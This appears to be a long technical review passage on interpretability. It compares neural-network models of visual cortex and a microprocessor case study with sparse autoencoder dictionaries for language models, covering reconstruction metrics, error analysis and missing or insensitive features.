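A predictive network is still easier to study than a neuron. Researchers can test it on a million images and inspect every step of its calculation, and several groups have used this to explain neurons' responses as well as predict them. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) modeled V4 in macaques. They alternated between recording neurons and retraining a network, so that each round of training could guide the next recordings. The resulting model had 60 million parameters, and they compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters and comparable accuracy.

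The compressed models were small enough for Cowley and colleagues to see how they worked. The models begin with similar filters, then each combines the results in its own way, a step the researchers call consolidation. They traced this step in a model neuron that detects dots and derived a hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-selective neurons in V4. Physiologists can test this hypothesis, but the compression alone can't confirm it, because a small model may compute the same responses as a real neuron in a different way.

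The minimodels have produced a similar prediction for V1. Du and colleagues showed mice many crops from 16 photographs of textures and looked for the stage of a minimodel at which the response begins to depend on the texture instead of the particular crop. Nearly all of this invariance appeared at the final step, where the model pools over space and adds up its second-layer channels, whereas the usual view is that it builds up gradually from layer to layer. If V1 works the same way, the inputs to a V1 neuron should show very little texture invariance. New sensors that record a neuron's inputs may make it possible to test this.

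In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described in words what individual neurons respond to, without first working out the mechanism. They used "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of individual neurons, for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and selected the 15 that excited each neuron most. For neurons with enough background activity to suppress, they also selected the 15 that excited them least. A language model captioned each photograph in detail and condensed the captions into a short description of what drives or suppresses the neuron. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. Because words specify position and angle poorly, the researchers also shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to find its strongest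 effect.

In both V1 and V4, the best of these pictures drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs. Random images, given the same search over position, size and angle, did so for only 8 or 9 per cent. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked just as well in V4, where 97.6 per cent of neurons fell below the 5th percentile. In V1 only 56.6 per cent did, compared with 23.5 per cent for random images. Lad and colleagues suggest that the fine patterns that suppress V1 neurons may be hard to put into words.

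This method is close to how researchers name the features of a dictionary, and it has the same weakness. Because the description is based on the neuron's most extreme responses, it can pass the test without predicting how the neuron responds to the ordinary images in between. For example, one V4 neuron responded to eye-like shapes whatever the background colour. Its description captured the eye, but the generated pictures did not reflect that the background colour made no difference. The twin also supplied both the evidence for each description and the test of it, with no new recordings from the animals, so any error in the twin that affects both steps would go unnoticed.

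Prokop et al. (2026) found such errors in a leading model of macaque V1 trained on natural images. They presented the work in a poster, *State-of-the-art DNN models of primary visual cortex*, at the FENS Forum, a European neuroscience conference. They repeated the classical experiments on the model, adapting the old stimuli to its field of view, resolution and training images so that any failure would not be due to an unfair test. The model reproduced several effects in outline. Its responses fell when a pattern extended beyond the receptive field, and it responded more strongly to black than to white. But the effects were often several times smaller than in animals, and so was the variation between neurons.

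Mante had fitted his model of the lateral geniculate nucleus to gratings and shown that it also worked on films. Prokop and colleagues instead tested models fitted to natural images on controlled patterns, and found that a model can score well on the images while getting the size of basic effects wrong on the patterns. Natural images apparently don't constrain these effects very tightly. A surround that strongly suppresses a neuron in an experiment may only slightly change its response to most photographs, so underestimating the suppression barely lowers a model's score.

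### A chip whose workings are known

Nobody can check an explanation of visual cortex against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to something that engineers already understand completely. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* uses a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. The processor's "behaviours" were three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. A satisfying explanation would resemble the one that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

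Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any of the others, fewer than 400, stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a game may or may not need in order to start, so none of them is a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call one that.

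Tuning curves were no more useful. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the examples they show directly helps set it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. Another analysis tested whether activity in one region of the chip predicts activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components. Some components matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

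Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data and a perfect wiring diagram, so the experiment's shortcomings can't be blamed on either. They allow that better experiments might have helped. If they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, the lesions would have been easier to interpret, and someone who already understood binary numbers might have searched for an adder and found one. Part of what they lacked, then, was an idea of what the chip was computing.

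A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design computers in layers that don't depend on each other's inner workings, so that the same game can run on different hardware. A transistor's activity therefore need not have any simple relation to the game. Brains and artificial neural networks develop through gradual changes to the whole system, and the essay's author suspects that this ties their internal activity more closely to the world. Researchers have found brain cells that respond to one particular person and have erased specific memories in animals. They have also found interpretable features in language models and used them to steer the output.

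The objection weakens the comparison, although the author admits that the explanation based on gradual training is a guess. The objection also addresses only part of Jonas and Kording's question. The essay accepts that finding and steering internal variables does not fully explain how a brain or a language model produces its output. Three of the chip's six components also tracked real signals, yet they gave Jonas and Kording little insight into how the chip works.

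*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) offers a remedy that uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, and it can do so in decimal or binary, with gears or circuits. The paper argues that research on artificial networks has concentrated on the parts and neglected what the network computes. This fits the case of the adder, which is hard to recognise without some idea of addition.

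### What changes when the network is artificial

Several of the obstacles that produced the 85 per cent do not exist in artificial neural networks. These networks have no noise ceiling, so researchers do not have to discard half the units as unreliable, as Du and colleagues did. They can record every unit, including those that are almost always silent. They can also rerun a text with one word changed, without the drift that Köster and Olshausen faced over a few hours with an anaesthetised cat. Interventions are exact too. An experimenter can change one number in one layer, observe the effect and restore the number, whereas a brain lesion usually destroys many cells at once, and other regions may take over their function.

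The chip had all these advantages too, so they can't be sufficient. Nonlinearity remains an obstacle, and researchers still have to choose which inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, and any account of a feature is based on a tiny sample of them, just as the study of V1 was based on bars and gratings. A feature can also track a concept that the network never uses, much as some transistors tracked brightness.

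An artificial network is in one respect harder to study than the chip, because researchers are less certain how to divide it into parts. Jonas and Kording knew that the transistor was the right part to remove. In a language model, polysemantic neurons are poor units, and the features researchers use instead are estimates. An experimenter can therefore record and change every number in the network and still divide it into the wrong parts.

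## How much of a layer's activity a dictionary reconstructs

Reconstruction error is the easiest to measure of the ways a dictionary can lose information, because researchers can record an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ for every token that passes through a layer. They usually summarise the error as variance explained, loss recovered or compute-equivalent loss. The first compares the reconstructions with the original activations, and the other two measure how well the network still predicts text when the reconstructions replace the originals. A dictionary can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

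### Variance explained

The usual definition is

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation and both means run over a large sample of tokens.

The variance explained by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) isn't comparable with the V1 models' scores, even though it needs no correction for a noise ceiling. Du and colleagues' networks had to predict a neuron's response from an image, whereas an SAE receives the activation it has to reproduce. It could copy that activation perfectly if training did not limit it to a few active features, so a figure for variance explained means little without the number of active features.

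In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's middle layer, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were active at all.

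Published percentages use different formulas. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, distinguishes three. The formula above divides the average error by the average variance. SAELens, a software library for SAEs, and SAEBench, a benchmark for them, instead computed the ratio for each token and averaged the results. The third version computes the ratio for each dimension of the activation and then averages.

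Computing the score from totals can give a very different result from averaging each token's score. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, while another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. Using the totals gives 1 − 10.9/101, or 89 per cent. Averaging the two tokens' scores, 90 and 10 per cent, gives 50 per cent. For a set of real dictionaries, Heimersheim found that the two scores were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them differed from layer to layer.

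Heimersheim also tested whether a high score shows that activations really are sums of sparse features. He sorted the activations of two layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This is equivalent to a dictionary with one active feature per token, and it explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Basic SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90 per cent with many more active features. His first comparison had mixed two of the formulas, which made clustering look as good as dictionaries with over 100 active features. He took the corrected result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

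A single direction can also dominate the score. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in ten open models. In the middle layers, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

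share unexplained = w × (share unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere)

The dictionaries reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term was close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other directions together held only about 1/890 of the total variance (1 − w). The dictionary left 33 per cent of the variance in those directions unexplained, but this was only 0.04 per cent of the total, so the reported score was 99.96 per cent.

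With 64 features active per token, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, depending on the model. The dominant direction inflates the overall score less in some published dictionaries. In McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 (2025), the share of variance unexplained outside that direction was about 2.1 times the share unexplained overall. A dictionary that explains 65 per cent of the variance overall on one model may therefore be no worse than one that explains 99 per cent on another.

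The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero, then trained new dictionaries from different random starting points. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. These dictionaries used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k highest feature scores and sets the rest to zero, and training did not penalize how strongly features activate. As a result, many different groups of features can rebuild the same direction, as long as their other components cancel. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and makes predictions much worse, even though that feature may not correspond to anything in particular.

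To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top features then recurred between runs. The error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 per cent in the other models.

### Loss recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To test a dictionary, researchers replace x with x̂, let the later layers run as usual and measure the loss again. They then compare the damage with that of replacing the activation with zeros:

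loss recovered = 1 − (loss with dictionary − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with zeros is 10.0 and the loss with the dictionary is 2.4. The dictionary has recovered 1 − 0.4/8, or 95 per cent. But an increase of 0.4 is large for a language model. It lowers the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) from 13.5 per cent to 9.1 per cent. The losses of the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models in the open Pythia family differ by only roughly 0.3.

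The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, and the resulting loss of 10.0 is close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens. The baseline loss is much lower when the dictionary replaces a single MLP. If removing the MLP raises the loss only from 2.0 to 2.1, a dictionary with a loss of 2.02 scores 80 per cent, although it raises the loss by one twentieth as much as the dictionary that scored 95.

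Scores near the top of the scale are also of little use for telling which dictionary is better. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the loss recovered from 99.5 to 99.7 per cent. These dictionaries were hardly sparse, with nearly 2,000 features active per token.

Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the correct token. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, a second token 0.4 and a third 0.1. If the dictionary swaps the last two probabilities, the loss does not change. Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, therefore prefers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole of the two distributions:

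KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability with the dictionary in place. In the example, KL is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.1 ln ¼, or about 0.42. One commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that an explanation needs to be this faithful, since some differences between wrong tokens may be noise that nobody wants to explain. Gurnee replied that KL already gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave a low probability.

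### Compute-equivalent loss and the GPT-4 dictionary

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a more meaningful scale for the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, ask how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the original model with the dictionary in place. If L(c) is the loss of a comparable model trained with a share c of the original's compute, the compute-equivalent loss is the value of c for which

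L(c) = loss with dictionary

Loss usually falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose that L(c) = 2.0 × c^(−0.08), where c is the fraction of the full training compute, so the fully trained model has a loss of 2.0, as in the earlier example. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.0 × 10^0.08, or about 2.4. The dictionary that recovered 95 per cent of the loss therefore leaves the model with the same loss as one trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

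Gao and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-4. They trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. Replacing those activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of its pretraining compute. The reconstructions still avoided 98.2 per cent of the loss increase caused by replacing the activations with zeros.

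Neither figure measures the share of GPT-4's computation that the dictionary explains. The compute figure sounds dramatic partly because returns to compute diminish. In the invented curve above, cutting compute from 100 to 10 per cent raises the loss by 0.4, and cutting it again to 1 per cent raises it by another 0.5. A model trained with a tenth of the compute doesn't lose nine tenths of its abilities. It also may not make the same mistakes as a large model with a damaged layer, even if their average losses are equal. Still, the compute figure is more informative than the other because it compares the damaged model with a working language model.

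The result applies to one layer, and it says nothing about whether people can interpret the features.

### Why a close reconstruction can do so much damage

Variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers may weight the directions quite differently. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and little effect on the network's output, while another has a variance of 1 and determines which of two words the network predicts next. A dictionary that reproduces only the first direction explains 99 per cent of the variance but loses the information needed to choose between the words. Delisle and Tan's results show that real activations can be at least this lopsided, although they don't show that the dominant direction is useless. Massive activations attract attention to particular tokens, and removing the weights that generate them can severely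 damage a model.

The two kinds of measure agree when researchers change only the dictionary's size. Gao and colleagues kept the number of active features fixed and found that the increase in loss closely followed a power law in the reconstruction error. But the relation also depended on the type of dictionary, since TopK dictionaries degraded GPT-2's predictions less than the alternatives did at the same reconstruction error.

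*ReSAE* (2026) trains dictionaries on the part of an activation that a linear map cannot predict. On Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained less of the original variance than ordinary SAEs, but they recovered the model's loss better when dictionaries replaced several layers at once.

Another approach is to train for the predictions directly. End-to-end SAEs minimise the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output with the dictionary in place. They tend to have a large reconstruction error and a small effect on the output. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 on a mixture of the two goals:

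loss = (error + αβ × KL) / (1 + β)

The error is the mean squared reconstruction error, β is the weight the researchers choose for KL, and α rescales KL to the same size as the error so that values of β are comparable across layers. A dictionary trained only on KL could reach the right output through a different computation, so a low KL is weaker evidence that a dictionary captures the original computation if it was trained to lower KL.

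### Are the errors worse than random ones?

If later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, using 2 million tokens of text. For each activation x, he replaced x with the SAE's reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from x, and compared the effects on the output. The reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point, depending on the layer.

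Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for why an SAE's errors do more damage than random ones. Shrinkage makes an SAE's reconstructions too short, but shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect on the output. The SAE's error still did more than twice as much damage as the random one when he changed only one token, so errors reinforcing one another across tokens don't explain the gap. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme cases weren't responsible either. The gap was smaller in dictionaries for the output of attention layers, with ratios between 0.9 and 1.7.

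For single tokens in layer 6, Gurnee compared the damage done by the SAE's reconstruction with the damage done by 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. The tokens with the largest average gaps between the two had no obvious pattern. They looked rather rare, but Gurnee found no correlation between frequency and gap across all tokens. Tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in others.

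He first suggested that random points make an unfair comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so about half its squared length falls in dimensions the model doesn't use. An SAE is trained on real activations, so its errors are more likely to fall in the 500 the model does use.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this explanation. They took the difference between two real activations from unrelated contexts, scaled it to the length of the SAE's error and added it to the original activation. They did the same with pairs of artificial activations that had the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. Most of the gap disappeared against either baseline. In layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features did almost the same damage as the artificial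 baseline, though the match was less close in some other layers.

This removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The difference between two real activations contains whatever distinguishes one context from another, so an error that does similar damage may well contain information the model uses. Both experiments used GPT-2 small, and Gurnee had warned that other models might behave differently.

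A commenter on Gurnee's post argued that his result could count in favour of SAEs. A random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to every feature, so it changes each one only slightly, and a network that filters out small readings would hardly respond. A good dictionary with slightly wrong feature strengths would produce errors that lie along a few real features and change them a lot, so it would do more damage than random noise of the same size. Gurnee thought this explanation was incomplete, because it predicts that SAE errors should be consistently bad, and many were not.

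### Predicting the error from the activation

Measuring the size of a reconstruction error and the damage it does doesn't show what the error contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this by trying to predict the error. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and a published set of SAEs that varied in size and number of active features. They fitted each predictor on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

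They began with the squared length of the error, ‖e‖², where e = x − x̂. They looked for one fixed vector a that made

a · x ≈ ‖e‖²

This formula predicted between 86 and 95 per cent of the variation in the squared length, depending on the SAE. Token identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's loss were all worse predictors, except in the first few layers, where token identity predicted the squared length better than the activation did.

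A simple example shows how a weighted sum can predict a squared length. Suppose that a dictionary lacks two features, which lie at right angles and have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are active. Let a be 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second. If only the first feature is active, a · x is 2 × 2 = 4. If both are active, it is 4 + 9 = 13. In each case, this is the correct squared length. The prediction works less well when strengths vary or the directions overlap, but the high scores are what we would expect if much of the error consisted of sparse features that the dictionary lacks.

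Next, Engels and colleagues predicted the error itself, with a matrix B chosen to make

Bx ≈ e

A linear map from the activation predicted 30 to 72 per cent of the variance in the SAE's error. If the SAE's dictionary has no feature in some direction, the error contains the activation's whole component in that direction, which a linear map can easily extract. Mistakes about which features are active are harder to predict this way, because features switch on and off at thresholds.

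Reconstructions from these SAEs were about 10 per cent shorter than the originals, but B does more than correct for this. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x. If B only corrected the length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, and the similarity would be close to 1.

The prediction divides the error into a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear part, e − Bx. Wider dictionaries had less linear error. With the number of active features held at about 60, the nonlinear error stayed almost constant as the dictionary grew. For example, if a small dictionary left 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 15 points linear and 15 nonlinear, a larger one might leave 22 per cent, with 7 points linear and 15 nonlinear. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but Engels and colleagues had fewer dictionaries to compare there.

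Larger dictionaries also failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted the length of a larger dictionary's error on each token by multiplying the length of a small dictionary's error by one constant for all tokens. The predictions were accurate even between dictionaries of very different sizes, though less so as the difference in size grew. On individual tokens, too, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

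To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, they trained a new SAE on each, using an original dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54 per cent of the linear error and 59 per cent of the nonlinear error unexplained. A language model's descriptions of the new features were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear error than for the nonlinear error. These differences support the distinction, but they are modest, and the SAE trained on nonlinear error still found some structure in it.

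When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as noise that the later layers ignore.

### Missing features, dense signals and introduced error

Engels and colleagues interpret these results with a model in which only some of an activation is a sparse sum of features. The rest is dense, which means that a small number of directions can't represent it. It could include noise or information that the network encodes nonlinearly. In this model, the reconstruction error has three sources:

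error = missing features + dense signal + introduced error

An SAE creates introduced error when it learns a feature's direction imperfectly or assigns the feature the wrong strength. Engels and colleagues think the linear error is mostly missing features and dense signal, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

They checked this on artificial data in which every feature was known. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and passed them through the SAE again. They hid part of the dictionary to simulate missing features, added noise to the input to simulate dense signal, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. But when they built the artificial data from random directions instead of SAE features, the method gave the wrong pattern even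 without noise. The division of the error is therefore reliable only to the extent that real features resemble those that SAEs learn.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a better encoder would reduce the nonlinear error, much of which SAEs may introduce. They kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used a slower search to choose the active features and their strengths for each activation. This reduced the total share of variance unexplained by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part. Allowing more active features per token did reduce the nonlinear part, which suggests that this error comes less from the encoder's calculation than from the directions themselves or the limit on how many can be active at once. Engels and colleagues could also predict up to about 10 per cent of the error from SAEs on earlier components of the network.

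The evidence for dense signal comes mainly from how dictionaries improve with size. Gao and colleagues found that their curves fitted much better if they allowed for an error that no number of features would remove. By their formula for GPT-4, this error is about 20 per cent of the variance with 32 active features per token and 16 per cent with 512. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure that are hard for SAEs to learn. When Engels and colleagues extended their own curves to very large dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain at any size, as it would with a dense signal. But both results are extrapolations, and neither shows what the signal is.

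Position information in GPT-2 is a likely example. The model adds each token's position in the text to the residual stream, where it takes up about 20 dimensions, according to Gurnee. An SAE would need about 20 active features on every token just to reproduce the position accurately. A penalty on active features discourages this, so the SAE may represent position badly even though the information is simple and present on every token.

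*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons why models perform worse with reconstructed activations. The SAEs might be poorly trained, the limit on active features might be too strict, part of the signal might be dense, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. Better training or a larger dictionary could recover missing features, but neither would help much with information that isn't sparse.

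The case for missing features is the strongest of the three, because linear error falls, as it predicts, when the dictionary is larger or the range of text is narrower. Narrower text gives a dictionary of the same size fewer features to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. They also left less linear error, so a larger proportion of the remaining error was nonlinear.

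A general-purpose dictionary has to divide its features among all subjects, so it is likely to leave out many of the rarer medical concepts. The medical dictionaries had features for some of these, such as taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. However, a dictionary trained only on medical text may have no features for much of what the model does on other text.

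## Features that are never learned or fail to fire

General-purpose dictionaries leave out many rarer concepts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah made a rough estimate of how many. By his count, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained 13 million features, including some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's street intersections and small coffee shops. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these places has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

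Olah suggested that these features may be a kind of "dark matter" that influences the model but is too rare for researchers to find. Engels and colleagues later used the same term for the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. The share of features a dictionary misses can be very different from the share of variance it leaves unexplained. Templeton and colleagues speculate that features may follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. If 1.3 billion features followed this law exactly, and a dictionary contained only the most common 1 per cent, the missing 99 per cent would account for about a fifth of the times a feature was active.

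### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had features in their dictionaries. They gave the model a phrase naming each concept, such as "the physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. The model described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

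Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of features that are ever active)

The largest dictionary had about 12 million active features, so its threshold for learning a concept was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features, though this extrapolates far beyond the dictionary sizes tested.

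Rare concepts appear in few training examples. In 8 billion tokens, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times, and one that occurs once in a billion appears about eight times. Leaving out the rarer concept also adds a thousand times less to the average error, so a dictionary of limited size lowers its loss more by using its features for common concepts.

Training on more text would help, but it would take much more compute. If every feature needs the same number of examples, a dictionary with 100 times as many features needs 100 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of text, so it would rise 10,000-fold. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did.

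Even a perfect feature for a very rare concept might look useless. Templeton and colleagues looked for inactive features in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have about a 99 per cent chance of never activating in that sample. Electrode recordings in V1 can miss slow-firing neurons in a similar way.

These results don't show why rare concepts lack features. The dictionary may have been trained on too few examples, or the model may never have formed the feature. The dictionary and the model were trained on very similar text, so the same concepts were rare for both. Researchers can tell these explanations apart with artificial data, because they decide which features exist in it.

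In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and of active features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the directions the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

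Dictionaries can also miss features that aren't rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. The experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct most of the variance and still miss most of the features, although its random directions, packed 32 to a dimension, may be harder to recover than the features of a real model.

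Image models have similar trouble with rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tries to match dictionary features to labelled properties of birds. For the rare property of purple underparts, the match retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that colouring.

One remedy is to make rare concepts more common in the training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs that do this. The method uses search tools to collect text on one subject and changes the loss to give rare concepts more weight (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). If a search gathers every mention of a once-in-a-billion concept into a thousandth of the original text, the concept becomes a thousand times as common. But researchers have to know which subject to search for, whereas Templeton and colleagues valued dictionaries partly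 because they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

### Whether every fact needs its own feature

Olah's estimate assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each shop or street. Templeton and colleagues point out that a combination of features can also identify something. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. A set of 1,000 features contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A dictionary with no feature for a particular London borough may therefore still preserve the information the model has about it.

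Some evidence suggests that dictionaries share features in this way. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. Sharing reduces the number of features needed, but anyone interpreting a shared feature has to check which other features are active to tell which token is present.

A network may not treat a concept as a single unit even when an SAE has a dedicated feature for it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of a first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

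However, a combination of common features may not identify a specific thing. The features for "coffee shop" and a neighbourhood apply equally well to many shops, so a model that can tell which street one of them is on must have something else to distinguish it. That could be a feature for the shop or the tokens of its name, which later layers use to look up the street. Olah's argument is compatible with either explanation. A more direct test would be to replace the model's activations with their reconstructions and ask it about the boroughs that have no feature. Correct answers would show that the reconstructions had preserved the information.

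The hundredfold estimate is therefore a guess about how many separate things the model can discuss. It gives the number of missing features only if each thing has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of "all the features", but doubted whether this was the right way to frame the question.

### Features that stay silent

A dictionary can have a feature for a concept and still miss many examples of it. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish two properties of a feature:

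specificity = probability that the concept is present when the feature is active

sensitivity = probability that the feature is active when the concept is present

Suppose a sample contains 1,000 passages about neuroscience, and a feature is active in 200 of them and in 10 passages about other subjects. Its specificity is 200/210, or 95 per cent, but its sensitivity is only 20 per cent. Anyone who named the feature by reading the passages in which it was active would see almost only neuroscience, and would not see the 800 neuroscience passages it missed.

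Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of four concepts whose features Templeton and colleagues had described in detail. The sample contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, did not activate on most of the snippets about their concepts. For example, the brain sciences feature stayed at zero on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through a scar, as did the tourist attractions feature on a description of Angkor Wat.

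Other features covered some of these gaps. One was active near the word "brain", often where the original feature was not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept. The researchers concluded that a family of features may together represent a broad topic, so one feature's sensitivity understates how well the dictionary covers the topic. But they couldn't account for every clear example with interpretable features, and they presented the work as preliminary.

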